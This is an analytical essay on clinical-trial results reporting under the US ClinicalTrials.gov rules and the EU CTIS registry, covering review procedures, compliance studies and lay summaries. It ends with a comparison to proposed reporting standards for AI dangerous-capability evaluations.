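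In the back-pain example, a reader of the article about sleep could now open the protocol and find pain listed first. If the company changed its primary outcome during the trial, the protocol should show the change as an amendment. A change made while patients were still enrolling may be innocent, but one made after the last patient's final visit needs a good explanation.

These documents have limits as evidence. The sponsor need not upload them until the results are due, so until then outsiders may have only the registry entry. The Final Rule also sets no standard for what a protocol must contain, and publishing a vague plan doesn't make it easier to check.

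Sponsors may redact names, addresses and other personal information, as well as trade secrets and confidential commercial information. They may not redact anything that NIH requires elsewhere in the record, which ought to protect the description of each outcome. Some commenters feared that companies would remove details that readers need. NIH replied that, in its experience, protocols contain no proprietary information, and that it might contact a sponsor that appeared to have redacted a required item. But it does not plan to check whether the redacted passages are confidential, so a sponsor that applies the definition too broadly is unlikely to be caught.

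### Why the record has no summary

The 2007 law also called for two summaries of each trial, a plain-language one for patients and a technical one, provided that the government found they could be included "without being misleading or promotional". NIH interpreted this to mean that sponsors would have to be able to produce summaries that met this standard consistently. A trial may have many outcomes and adverse events, and anyone who writes a short summary has to choose among them. The agency also doubted that a brief summary of one trial could give a patient or doctor enough context to interpret the results.

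NIH consulted an FDA advisory committee on risk communication and asked the public how to keep sponsors honest. Commenters suggested templates, peer review and independent medical writers. None proposed a way to find out whether summaries could be written consistently without promotion. The government also worried that companies would use summaries to promote medicines for unapproved uses, and it declined to require them until there was more research. The regulation still did not require them in June 2026.

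The experiments on spin give some support to this caution, since even experienced clinicians had a higher opinion of a treatment after reading a favourably worded conclusion. NIH applied the same reasoning to the record's optional comment boxes, where sponsors can describe an analysis but should generally not interpret it.

Without a summary, a patient who opens a results record finds means and standard deviations with no explanation of what they imply. Sponsors may post the consent form that participants signed, which helps partly because it describes the trial in ordinary language, but it was written before the results and does not include the findings. The EU's lay summaries and California's AI summaries both rely on the kind of prose that NIH left out.

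### Costs and objections

NIH estimated that an average results record would take 40 hours to prepare, up from 25 under the earlier requirements. The estimates it had gathered ranged from 6 to 60 hours, depending on the trial's complexity and whether researchers had already assembled the data for an article. NIH allowed another 20 hours for updating the results and 24 for registration and its updates. For research that often takes years, the total is 84 hours per trial, or about two weeks of one person's time.

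The agency estimated that the rule would cost $59.6 million a year and about $17,907 per trial. With the 7,400 trials a year that NIH expected, the per-trial figure implies a total of about $133 million, so the annual figure probably counts only what the rule added to existing costs.

NIH received nearly 900 comments on the draft rule. More than half were identical requests to cover all clinical trials, which NIH said the law did not allow. Most of the objections below came from people who thought the draft required too much.

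| Objection | NIH's reply |
|---|---|
| The work takes longer than NIH estimates, especially at small institutions without trained staff | Forty hours is a reasonable average; NIH added a separate estimate of institutions' compliance costs |
| Competitors will learn from the results of unapproved products | The record contains only summary data, and sponsors still developing a product can delay results for up to two more years |
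| Before approval, sponsors should have to post only primary or key secondary outcomes | Selective reporting would give the public an incomplete and possibly skewed picture |
| Protocols will confuse the public and discourage volunteers | Protocols improve understanding in general, and sponsors upload them after recruitment has ended |
| Counting the people with adverse events in each organ system differs from EU practice | NIH dropped that requirement |
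| The menus for statistical tests are too rigid | NIH added an "other" option and space to explain it |

NIH conceded several points of format but refused to let sponsors choose which main results to post. It answered concerns about competition less completely than those about selective reporting. A rival can still learn from a summary that an approach has failed, and NIH claimed that saving others from repeating failures was one of the rule's benefits. Its stronger argument was that the public benefit outweighs the commercial loss.

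### What registry records add to journal articles

The registry's simplest benefit is that it contains trials that journals do not. In *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013) searched for journal articles matching a random sample of late-stage drug trials with posted results. They found no article for half of the 594 eligible trials, although some of these may have reached a journal later.

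For 202 trials with both a record and an article, the team checked whether each source gave the details researchers need for a meta-analysis.

| Type of information | Complete in the registry | Complete in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of participants | 64% | 48% |
| Results for the primary outcome | 79% | 69% |
| Adverse events | 73% | 45% |
| Serious adverse events | 99% | 63% |

The gap between records and articles was widest for harms. Among the 20 trials with only academic funding, 75% of the records but 5% of the articles had complete data on adverse events. The sample is small, but it suggests that a form can help researchers report side effects they would otherwise leave out, even when they have no commercial reason to hide them.

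Articles did better on some items. They gave the number of people screened for eligibility in 65% of trials, while registry records did so in 1%. The US rules have no required field for that number. When the primary outcome was a yes-or-no event, such as a stroke, 66% of articles and 55% of records gave the number of events in each arm. Records often lacked this number because sponsors had entered a percentage instead. Riveros and colleagues also criticised the 5% threshold for minor adverse events, which other experts had already called poor practice.

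All of these records predate the Final Rule, and all came from sponsors who had posted something when many had not, so the comparison shows only how a form affects reporting by sponsors who fill it in. *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* found a similar pattern in a later sample. Of 202 trials with serious adverse events in the registry and a matching article, 30 (15%) had an article that reported no such events or did not mention them.

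The deaths table became mandatory on a known date, so it offers a cleaner test of whether requiring a field changes what gets reported. *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers 45 published trials of hay-fever treatments. Reporting deaths can mean stating that nobody died. Of the 35 trials that ended before the rule took effect, 17 reported deaths in the article and four in the registry. All ten later trials reported deaths in the registry, but only four did so in the article.

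*Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* found a similar shift in trials of knee replacement. Before the rule, 23 of 60 registry records and 52 of the 60 articles omitted deaths. Afterwards, one record and 25 of 32 articles omitted them. Both samples are small, but the articles barely changed, which suggests that the records didn't improve simply because researchers had become more open about deaths.

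### Where the two accounts disagree

A complete record can still be wrong, and records often conflict with the journal articles on the same trials. *Reporting Discrepancies Between the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database and Peer-Reviewed Publications* (Hartung, Zarin and colleagues, 2014) compared the two sources for 110 trials. The description of the primary outcome differed in 15% of the trials, and its value differed in 20%. In 80%, the record and the article listed different numbers of secondary outcomes.

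In 38 trials, the registry and the article gave different numbers of people with serious adverse events, and the registry's number was higher in 33 of them. Five articles stated or implied that no serious adverse events had occurred, although the registry listed some. Hartung and colleagues could not tell which source was more accurate because they had only the two public accounts to compare.

Some apparent conflicts come from different ways of presenting the same data. In one example from Riveros and colleagues, the registry listed the average score at the end of the trial (1.12 in the treatment arm and 1.14 in the control arm), while the article gave the average change from the start (0.59 and 0.54). Both may be correct, but the treatment arm has the lower number in one source and the higher number in the other, and a reader cannot convert between them without the starting scores. The team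 could not compare the main result in 96 of the 202 trials because of differences in format and missing data. The required baseline data, the analysis plan and the specified metric should now make such cases easier to resolve.

For secondary outcomes, the larger problem is that many appear only in the registry or only in the journal. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reported on a comparison in which 619 secondary measures of benefit appeared in both. The results conflicted for 9% of these and could not be compared for 37%. Only 16% of all the secondary measures appeared in both with matching results.

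Discrepancies between registry records and publications are common even in high-impact journals. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one in 74% of phase 3 trials that these journals published between January 2016 and June 2017. These trials almost certainly ended too early for the Final Rule's results requirements to apply, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the rule has helped.

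Researchers need a third source to find out whether the registry or the journal article is right. *Reporting of harms in oncological clinical study reports* used the long reports that companies submit to the European medicines regulator. The number of patients with a serious adverse event differed between the company's report and the registry in 15 of 32 cancer trials, and between the report and the article in 5 of 13. The number of patients who quit because of side effects differed between the report and the registry in 23 of 26 trials. Some of these gaps may reflect different cut-off dates or definitions, but a reader who sees only the registry cannot tell. NIH staff check each sponsor's submission to the registry for apparent errors and inconsistencies, but they do not verify it against the underlying data.

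## How ClinicalTrials.gov checks submitted results

The National Library of Medicine (NLM), the part of NIH that runs ClinicalTrials.gov, did not expect to do much checking when it opened the results database in 2008. Its staff thought nobody could tell whether a number was correct without something to compare it with, according to *ClinicalTrials.gov and Related Projects* (Zarin, Williams and colleagues, 2013). Sponsors then began to submit entries that could not be correct whatever the data were, such as "823 hours/day", an example from *Key ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* by Zarin (2017), the registry's director at the time.

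### From submission to posting

Software checks each record before the sponsor can submit it. An error blocks submission, a warning marks a blank field that the law may require, and a note marks something that looks odd. If the company in the blood-pressure trial entered that 310 people had completed an arm that 300 started, it would get an error. The library reserves errors for rules that hold in every trial, because a rule with even rare exceptions would block some correct records.

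A member of the library's staff then reads the record. Reviewers need advanced training in epidemiology, biostatistics or a related field, but they do not specialise by disease. The library first tried its senior registration reviewers, who lacked this background, and also tried part-time reviewers from an academic medical centre, who had it but struggled to learn the submission system well enough. Early on, two people read each new submission and commented on everything, including spelling mistakes. As the volume grew, the library cut this to one reviewer, who concentrates on problems that would stop a reader from understanding the data. By 2013 it was assigning resubmitted records at random, so that reviewers saw one another's comments, and two senior colleagues rechecked a sample of each reviewer's work every month.

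The reviewer returns the record with comments, which the library has labelled "major" or "advisory" since April 2017. The sponsor must correct or otherwise address every major issue within 25 calendar days for results, or 15 for a registration, but may ignore the advisory ones. The library then reviews the revised record, and the process repeats until no major issues remain. The library has more leverage over new registrations, because it withholds the trial's identification number until the review is over.

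For years the public could not see results until the review ended. The Final Rule changed this by requiring the library to post results within 30 days of submission, even if the review is unfinished. An association of research universities objected that "bad data shared publicly is worse than delayed data". *Updated Quality Control and Posting Procedures* (2019) explained how the library would comply from about January 2020, for applicable clinical trials that began on or after 18 January 2017. A record still under review carries a general notice and a brief public comment beside each entry with a major issue, while the sponsor gets more detailed advice in private. Every version stays in a public archive. The universities' concern is reasonable for readers who skip the notice, but results with flagged errors are more useful to readers than no results, and flagging the errors publicly gives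 the sponsor a reason to fix them.

### What the reviewers look for

The library publishes its requirements as *ClinicalTrials.gov Results and Document Upload Quality Control Review Criteria* (2018). The table pairs the main requirements with entries that would fail them. Most of these entries come from the library's documents and talks, but those on sleep, side effects and the missing outcome are made up.

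| Requirement | Entry that fails | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | "823 hours/day" | A day has 24 hours |
| A meaningful measure | "Time to survival" | Researchers can time a death, but survival has no moment of onset |
| Consistent numbers | More participants analysed than started the trial | Nobody can join a trial at the analysis stage |
| An explained scale | Performance status of 0, 1 or 2 | No range, and no sign of which end is better |
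| Matching title, unit and data | "Hours of sleep", with "participants" as the unit | The unit counts people, not hours |
| A defined criterion | "Participants with response" | No definition of a response |
| A specific time frame | "Until end of study" | The length of follow-up is unclear |
| A neutral title | "Decrease in Systolic Blood Pressure" | The title presumes the result; "Change in" would pass |
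| Collected data only | "999" for a missing value | A reader could mistake it for a measurement |
| A calculated p-value | The significance threshold, such as 0.05 | The threshold is not a result |
| Results as data | "The drug had few side effects", without figures | A conclusion replaces the numbers |
| Complete outcomes | A planned secondary outcome with no data and no explanation | The reader cannot tell what happened to it |
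| Specific adverse events | "Cardiac disorders" | The term covers many conditions; "atrial fibrillation" would pass |

The scale in the table comes from a fictitious trial that the library uses for training. Of its 29 patients, five score 0, 23 score 1 and one scores 2. The original record gave these counts correctly but left out what the scores meant, so a reader might well take 0 for the worst score. In the corrected record, the scale runs from 0 (fully active) to 4 (completely disabled), which shows that almost all the patients were in fairly good shape.

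ClinicalTrials.gov staff counted the most common faults in a sample of 215 submissions from 2015. *Characterizing Major Issues in ClinicalTrials.gov Results Submissions*, by Dobbins, Cox and colleagues, reports an invalid or inconsistent unit in 40%, a poorly explained scale in 26%, an internal contradiction in 24%, written results or conclusions in 22% and an unclear measure in 20%. Most of these faults would do little to help a sponsor hide bad results. They look more like mistakes by people who do not know how to fill in the form or, sometimes, do not know much statistics. Zarin describes an investigator who reported a p-value but denied that it came from a statistical test.

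Written conclusions leave room for spin. ClinicalTrials.gov reviewers reduce it by requiring data and neutral titles.

Reviewers can do all this without knowing cardiology because the record is a form. They could check some of the same things in an AI developer's risk-assessment summary, such as whether a test score comes with its maximum or whether the number of attempts is the same throughout. If the summary gave only a judgement, such as "low" risk, they would have very little to check.

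### What the reviewers do not check

A record can pass all these tests and still be false. Suppose the blood-pressure company entered one heart attack in the drug arm instead of four, and lowered the total for serious adverse events to match. The reviewer sees only summary figures, which would be consistent with one another. FDA statisticians, who work from the raw data, would have a much better chance of noticing the error.

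NIH's regulation forbids false or misleading information in a record and provides for penalties. But the library states in its criteria that its review cannot ensure a record meets this standard, and that a posted record does not necessarily comply with the reporting law.

Reviewers also do not judge whether the trial's design or analysis was appropriate. If a company compared its new drug with too low a dose of an old one, the record could pass as long as it described the doses clearly. Reviewers do not assess whether the conclusions follow from the data either, because the record has no field for conclusions and the review does not cover the sponsor's article or press release.

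The review partly covers outcome switching. Reviewers check that every pre-specified outcome has data or a valid explanation of why the data are missing. The submission system copies the outcomes from the registration into the results form, but at least in 2013 it let the sponsor edit their titles, descriptions and time frames. The criteria for the uploaded protocol cover matters such as the cover page, the date, patients' personal details and improper redactions, but include no step for comparing the protocol's outcomes with those in the results. In the back-pain trial, a company that changed "pain at week 12" to "pain at week 4" would therefore have a fair chance of passing, although anyone who looked in the archive could find the change.

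In 2017 the registry received about 140 results submissions a week and had 12 reviewers with doctorates. The Oxford team that checked journal articles took one to seven hours per trial. At that pace, a full comparison alone would have taken each reviewer about 12 to 82 hours a week.

### Pass rates and delays

Most submissions fail their first review. Zarin and colleagues reported figures for 2012, and Dobbins and colleagues for 2015. Tetteh, Nuamah and Keyes (2020) reported a later figure in *Addressing the quality of submissions to ClinicalTrials.gov for registration and results posting*. Tetteh and colleagues also measured the record of their own institution, Johns Hopkins University, before and after its staff began vetting submissions with a checklist.

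| Sponsors | Period | Results submissions | Passed at first review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2012 | – | About 36% |
| All | July to August 2015 | 358 | 33% |
| All | By 2020 | – | Under 25% |
| Johns Hopkins | Before the checklist | 44 | 11% |
| Johns Hopkins | With the checklist | 22 | 41% |

The Final Rule added required fields in 2017, which may explain some of the decline after 2015, but the three overall figures come from separate counts and may not be strictly comparable.

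Companies seem to do better than universities and other non-industry sponsors. In the 2015 sample, industry submissions averaged 1.9 kinds of major issue, compared with 2.5 for the others. Dobbins and colleagues do not give separate pass rates, so the size of the difference at first review is uncertain. A likely reason for the difference, given by Zarin and colleagues in their 2013 report, is that companies typically handle results centrally, whereas universities often leave them to scattered research teams whose members may have little practice with the form.

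Each failed review adds weeks. If the library takes 30 days for each round and the sponsor uses its full 25 days to reply, a record that passes on the second attempt spends 85 days in review. In 2012 the library reviewed about 265 results records a week and posted about 125, roughly two reviews for every record posted. Before the checklist, Johns Hopkins records averaged 2.2 rounds and 116 days in review. Of 30 trials that the reporting law covered or probably covered, the library posted results for only three within 30 days.

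With the checklist, the Johns Hopkins averages fell to 1.6 rounds and 39 days, and the library posted eight of 17 such trials within 30 days. This is a before-and-after comparison at a single university, with few records. By October 2019 the library had also cleared its own backlog, which may explain part of the shorter wait, but not the higher pass rate. Johns Hopkins staff drew up the simple checklist from the library's published criteria and its comments on their earlier submissions, so other universities could copy the method with little effort.

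Some delays are unrelated to the quality of submissions. The 2025 US government shutdown reportedly held up the processing and posting of records, according to a Citeline report on completed drug trials (2026).

### Complaints from sponsors and changes at the library

Researchers complain about the format as well as the time reporting takes. *Fighting for recovery on multiple fronts*, an article on spinal cord injury trials, describes the strict formatting of outcomes as a bigger challenge than finding staff. Unlike an ethics board, the registry does not accept text straight from a grant application. Researchers may also prioritize the results that their funder or a journal wants. The article also reports too little "policing" of records, some of which had blank fields or entries such as "unknown status". Both complaints can be true because a form can have strict formatting rules and still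 let researchers avoid giving information.

*Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* describes a similar burden in converting complex protocols into the registry's fields. It reports that only about half of NIH-funded trials met the deadline for reporting results between 2019 and 2022, and links such missed deadlines to this burden.

The library has stopped insisting on minor corrections, but it has mostly responded by offering help. In 2012 its staff held about 15 teleconferences a month with sponsors who had complex results, and by 2017 any sponsor could ask a reviewer for one-to-one assistance. The library also ran workshops for university staff who would then train their colleagues, and it has changed the form when a common kind of trial did not fit. For example, it added a way to count hips instead of patients, because one patient may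 have both hips in a trial. A redesigned submission system became the main one in August 2024, according to NLM Technical Bulletin's *Updates to the ClinicalTrials.gov Modernized PRS* (2025).

### Unfinished reviews in the FDA's 2026 reminders

On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials, including some whose results had not cleared the library's review and others that seemed to have no results. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), a post on an FDA law blog, advises sponsors to confirm that they have dealt with the reviewers' comments.

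Treating the two groups alike has a good legal basis, because the regulation requires a sponsor to correct its results as well as submit them. A sponsor that ignores the comments for longer than 25 days has met only part of that duty. If submission alone were enough, a sponsor could meet the deadline with meaningless results. For trials that began before 18 January 2017, the 30-day posting procedure does not apply, so an unfinished review has the same effect on the public as a missing submission.

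The argument is weaker for a sponsor that has answered every comment and is waiting for the library to review the new version. The sponsor cannot speed up that review, so counting its results as missing is a little unfair, although the reminder was only a request for voluntary compliance and imposed no penalty.

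## EU lay summaries and the unchecked documents in the CTIS registry

NIH kept summaries out of the US results record because nobody could show how to stop sponsors from making them promotional. By then, the European Union had already made them compulsory. Under Article 37 of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014*, the sponsor of a drug trial must submit both a scientific summary of the results and a lay summary to CTIS, whatever the trial's outcome.

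### Deadlines and permitted delays

Both documents are normally due within a year of the trial's end. The European Union defines the end as the last patient's last visit, or a later point if the protocol names one. The US deadline runs from the final measurement for the primary outcome, which may come much earlier. If the researchers in the blood-pressure trial measured the primary outcome at week 12 but followed patients for two years to count heart attacks, the European deadline would fall about 21 months after the American one. If a protocol includes an interim analysis, the sponsor must report its results within a year of that analysis.

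Several situations have their own rules. *CTIS public portal* (2024), a short guide from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs the registry, describes the rules for children and for early-stage trials.

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| The trial includes children | Both summaries are due within six months of the end |
| Scientific reasons rule out the one-year deadline | The sponsor must give the reasons and a later date in the protocol |
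| The sponsor pauses the trial and never resumes it | The trial counts as over when the sponsor abandons it, or after two years at the latest |
| A company applies to sell the drug | The full clinical study report is due within 30 days of the decision, or of the company's withdrawal |
| "Category 1" trials (mostly early-stage) in adults only | The sponsor submits on time, but CTIS publishes the summaries 30 months after the end |

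The two-year limit stops a company from indefinitely describing a failed trial as paused. The exception for scientific reasons is also fairly strict, because a sponsor must claim it in the protocol and so cannot wait to see whether the drug works. But the legal definition of a protocol includes later versions, so a sponsor could in principle add a delay while the trial is running.

### The ten items in a lay summary

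Annex V of the European Union's regulation lists what a lay summary must contain. The right-hand column shows what the company in the blood-pressure trial might write.

| Annex V item | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Identification of the trial | Title, protocol number and EU trial number |
| 2. Sponsor's name and contact details | Company name, address and email |
| 3. Where, when and why the trial took place | "We wanted to find out whether the drug lowers high blood pressure" |
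| 4. Participants, by region, age group and gender, and who could join | "600 adults took part, 350 of them in the EU; 288 were women and 145 were 65 or older" |
| 5. Medicines used | "Half took the drug and half took a placebo" |
| 6. Adverse reactions and their frequency | "About 9 in 100 people on the drug felt dizzy" |
| 7. Overall results | "Blood pressure fell by an average of 9 points on the drug and 5 on the placebo" |
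| 8. Comments on the outcome | "The drug worked slightly better than the placebo" |
| 9. Whether further trials are planned | "A longer trial will start next year" |
| 10. Where to find more information | Address of the registry page |

A summary can include all ten items and still mislead. Under item 7, the company could write only that blood pressure "fell by an average of 9 points in people who took the drug". That is true, but it also fell by 5 points in people who took the placebo, so the drug accounts for only 4 of the 9 points. Annex V does not require a comparison between the groups, or any figure for the main result.

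*Clinical Trials Regulation Questions & Answers Version 2.2*, a draft of the official guidance, advises sponsors to cover at least the primary endpoints, the EU's term for primary outcomes, in the lay summary. Under this advice, the back-pain company could not write only about sleep. If a trial stops early with too few patients or too little data, the summary should leave out the primary figures and state that a sound analysis was not possible. This avoids giving readers a meaningless average from six patients, but the sponsor first decides whether the data are insufficient.

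Item 6 has a less obvious gap, because it covers only adverse reactions, meaning harms that the medicine may have caused, and not all adverse events. If the blood-pressure company's doctors attributed the four heart attacks in the drug arm to the patients' age, the company could leave the heart attacks out of the lay summary, though the scientific summary would have to include them. In safety reports to regulators, the European Union (2014) forbids sponsors to downgrade an investigator's view of what caused an event, but Annex V contains no such safeguard.

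Item 8 leaves the most room for spin, because it resembles the conclusions section of a journal article.

Making a summary easier to read does not make it fairer. The European Commission's *Good Lay Summary Practice* recommends ways to write and translate lay summaries and to test them on members of the public. Such a test can show whether people understand the sentence about a 9-point fall. They probably would, but they would come away with too high an opinion of the drug. A tester would need the result for the placebo arm to spot the problem.

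The scientific summary should supply that result. Annex IV of the regulation lists 24 items for it, including results for every endpoint in the protocol, serious and non-serious adverse events, possible sources of bias, and a declaration that the information is accurate. It also requires the number of people screened, which the US results record does not. Anyone who doubts a lay summary can check it against the scientific summary, if the sponsor has submitted a usable one. California does not require AI developers to publish a standard set of results alongside their risk-assessment summaries.

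### The first 234 trials

Till Bruckner, founder of the campaign group TranspariMED, and eight colleagues published the first assessment of results reporting on CTIS in *Assessing Compliance with Reporting Requirements in European Phase II–IV Clinical Trials* (2026). They looked for both summaries for the 234 trials whose results were already due, and checked whether each scientific summary gave the number of participants and data on every primary outcome. Bruckner reports the main totals in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*. A letter from 20 health groups, coordinated by Health Action International (2026), breaks down the failures.

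| What the researchers found | Trials | Share of 234 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete results, on time | 116 | 50% |
| Complete results, late | 20 | 9% |
| No scientific summary | 47 | 20% |
| A scientific summary that lacked participant numbers, primary-outcome data or both | 47 | 20% |
| An adequate scientific summary but no lay summary | 4 | 2% |

Strictly, 94 of the 98 trials in the last three rows failed to make substantive results public. Bruckner counts all 98, but four had full scientific results and lacked only the lay summary.

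Sponsors had uploaded a scientific summary for 187 of the trials, and one in four of these failed a test of two basic items. In some, the sponsor stated that it had never analysed the results or was still analysing them. In others, the sponsor described the outcome vaguely without figures, or blacked out data on the main outcomes. In a few cases the researchers could not tell whether the trial had enrolled anyone. If sponsors had published lay summaries for these trials, readers would have had nothing to compare them with.

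According to STAT's *A key European clinical trial registry lacks complete and timely results*, sponsors had fully reported results for only 42% of the trials, which seems to conflict with the study's totals. In the study, 116 of 234 trials (50%) had complete results on time and another 20 had them late, which brings the share with complete results to 58%. The other 98 trials make up 42%, so STAT's figure is almost certainly the share that had *not* fully reported.

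The true rate of compliance with the law is probably lower than 58%. According to Citeline's *CTIS results in the spotlight*, the researchers checked only two of the 24 items in Annex IV and acknowledge that their rate is likely too high as a result. Citeline sells compliance services to sponsors, so it has an interest in worrying them about compliance, but the point is sound. A document could pass both checks without mentioning a single side effect. The researchers also applied the checks only to the scientific summaries, so we can learn little from the study's totals about whether the lay summaries were clear, complete or fair.

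Bruckner campaigns for trial transparency and may have looked hard for failures, but the two tests leave little room for opinion, the team has put its data and code online, and EMA informally supported the research. A more serious limitation is that the first trials to fall due in a new registry may be unusual. They probably include a larger share of short trials and trials that stopped early than the roughly 8,400 phase 2 to 4 trials now registered there, most of which are still running or finished only recently.

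The sample was too small to compare companies with universities. Older French figures suggest that universities and public hospitals may do worse. According to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026), registries had results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials completed in France in 2021, but only 21% of public-sector trials.

Failures also occurred in countries with more experience of trials. Spain's regulator was responsible for 52 of the 234 trials, more than any other. TranspariMED's *European health groups demand action on missing clinical trial results* counts 11 Spanish trials with no results, nine with inadequate documents and six that reported late, so at most half of the 52 had complied on time.

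### Why sponsors could upload empty documents

Bruckner says sponsors could upload "literally any junk in PDF format" because regulators never read it. CTIS has no template for results documents and does not check their contents automatically, according to Citeline, and the public sees the first version that a sponsor uploads. In the United States, the registry's software and reviewers would very likely stop a record that omitted the number of participants.

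Annex IV seems to have been written with a form in mind. It marks age and gender as "required" and other baseline characteristics as "optional", and it numbers the outcomes "End Point #1" and "End Point #2". The older EU registry had such a form. *Availability of results of clinical trials registered on EU Clinical Trials Register* (DeVito, Morley and colleagues, 2024) explains that sponsors entered their results in tables, although for older trials they could upload documents instead. The new registry was a step backwards because it lacked such a form.

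Registration data in CTIS support Bruckner's explanation. STAT reports that the same 234 trials had more than 99% of the expected registration data. Sponsors submit much of this information when they apply for permission to run a trial. A national regulator then has ten days to check that the application is complete, and the application lapses if the sponsor does not respond to a request for missing information. Sponsors therefore filled in nearly everything when a regulator was checking and the trial depended on it. Results are due after the trial is over, when the regulator can no longer withhold permission.

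Checking may not explain the whole difference, since registration is also easier. The sponsor already has the protocol and has no bad news to report. Still, the timing of a disclosure matters. An AI developer must provide its summary when it releases the model, so a regulator with the power to delay the release could insist on a complete document. California's law does not give the state that power.

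Some sponsors also withhold information from documents that are otherwise complete. Citeline's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals* describes full-page redactions in CTIS and concern that national regulators do little to challenge them. A form with required fields would make withholding information harder, at least for numbers, because any omission would leave a visible blank.

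EMA plans to require results in a structured numerical format, but by May 2026 it had not announced a date or said whether anyone would check the entries. The format alone would prevent the worst cases, but the US experience suggests that someone would still have to review the entries. TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results* puts the cost of the US review at up to $14.5 million a year. That would be about three cents per EU resident, but some agency would have to find the money and hire the staff.

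### The regulators' response

In September 2022, campaigners urged national regulators to plan how they would handle the first overdue results, in a joint report published by Health Action International (2022). CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back* reported that Austria, Belgium, Finland and Germany intended to use CTIS data alongside inspections in some situations. It also reported doubts about sanctions, which might be little used because they were likely to be slow and complex.

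On 15 June 2026, the 20 health groups asked EMA's management board for five measures. The board's chair replied on 2 July on behalf of EMA, the European Commission and the national regulators, in *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (EMA, 2026). The table compares the groups' requests with the situation in mid-November.

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| Send reminders to sponsors | CTIS sends automatic reminders before, on and after the deadline; sponsors can also choose to get them by email |
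| Show compliance data on CTIS | National regulators can now see which of their trials are overdue; EMA has no public dashboard |
| Check the quality of results documents | Better guidance and a planned publicity campaign for sponsors, but apparently no checks |
| Set up a clear process for extension requests | Not mentioned in the July letter |
| Track progress publicly | Quarterly reports now give the share of due trials without results |

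This was a quick response for trial regulation. One national regulator had told TranspariMED that it could not identify its own overdue trials, a basic problem that the monitoring tool fixed. EMA also expanded its guidance on trials that stop early and on what sponsors may redact. These measures should help sponsors who forgot the deadline or misunderstood the rules.

They will do less about sponsors who upload useless documents. The July letter calls the quality of the content a "shared responsibility" of the member states, the Commission and EMA. The member states supervise trials, the Commission oversees how countries apply the law, and EMA maintains the software, but none of these jobs includes reading the documents. Until one body has that task and the staff to do it, each can reasonably assume that another is responsible.

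The letter also points out that EMA publishes clinical data from companies' applications to sell new drugs. Those data are much more detailed than a summary, but a company that abandons a drug after a failed phase 2 trial never submits an application, so the summary on CTIS may be the only public account of the trial.

National regulators can legally punish sponsors that do not report, but Citeline found that none had yet done so over missing CTIS results. Reminders apparently do not escalate either, for example from an automatic email to a formal warning letter.

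### Why the official figure is so much lower

Bruckner (2026) reports in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that EMA's first quarterly figures, from September 2026, show less than 10% of due trials missing results. The study's equivalent figure seems to be 42%, or 50% including late trials. Both figures can be accurate because they measure different things.

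The biggest difference is in what counts as a result. EMA appears to count a trial as reported once the sponsor has uploaded a file, while Bruckner's team opened the file. If the team had checked only for a scientific summary, it would have counted 47 trials (20%) as missing results. Counting files without reading them therefore explains roughly two-thirds of the gap between 42% and 10%.

Timing probably explains much of the rest. TranspariMED's list of unreported trials was accurate as of November 2025, ten months before EMA's figures. In between, sponsors received more reminders and the study drew attention to the problem, so some sponsors probably reported late. EMA's total also includes trials whose results fell due after the researchers finished counting.

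Deadline extensions may also have led the study to overstate the number of late and missing results. A trial can look overdue to an outsider when its protocol allows a later date, so an exact count requires data on which sponsors have extensions. Bruckner mentions extensions as a possible reason why a dashboard under construction in Poland gives a different rate from EMA's. An extension would not excuse leaving the number of patients out of a finished document.

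Bruckner praises EMA for publishing the share of due trials that have reported results. This is a much better measure than the total number of results, which would rise every year even if compliance got worse. But a sponsor can improve the share by uploading a page that says the analysis is unfinished. DIA Global Forum's *Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* calls rising compliance with the EU regulation "a hollow achievement" if the published results lack essential information.

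EMA could estimate the share of inadequate scientific summaries behind its own figure without reading every document. Each year, its staff could apply the study's two tests to a random sample of 200 summaries, slightly more than Bruckner's team has already read. The estimate would be accurate to within about six percentage points.

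## Proposed reporting standards for AI dangerous-capability evaluations

California lets an AI developer choose the format of its risk-assessment summary, much as CTIS lets a sponsor upload any PDF. Researchers have proposed several ways to standardise such reports. The most detailed covers benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a system card should contain about its benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons. Its eight authors include researchers at METR and at SecureBio, which builds such benchmarks. Three of them separately expanded a co-author's earlier checklist, then merged their drafts. After 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society commented on the result, five people used a near-final version to score two published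 system cards, and the team clarified the wording in response.

A system card earns half a point on a criterion if it gives the minimum information, and a full point if it also gives all or most of the further details.

| Part | Criterion | Minimum | Further details for a full point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Relevance | The capability tested, who might misuse it and how | Why the test suits that capability |
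| | Meaning of scores | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges, and whether the developer set them before testing |
| | Example | One question and answer, with redactions if necessary | Whether it is typical |
| Test and grading | Size | Number of questions | How the developer chose them from a longer test |
| | Format | Type of answer, such as multiple choice | Unusual scoring; changes to another team's test |
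| | Answer key | Who wrote it | Quality checks |
| | Human graders | Qualifications and affiliations | Number and recruitment |
| | Human grading | Instructions; whether graders knew whose answer they were reading | Graders per answer; how they settled disagreements |
| | Human agreement | Whether it was high | A statistic |
| | Automated grader | The model used | Any modifications |
| | Automated grading | Instructions | An example prompt; number of gradings per answer |
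| | Check on automated grader | Whether anyone compared it with people or another grader | A statistic, or the reason for not checking |
| Elicitation | Version | Versions tested; whether one matches the released model | Estimated difference in capability |
| | Safeguards | Which were active; attempts to bypass them | How thorough the attempts were |
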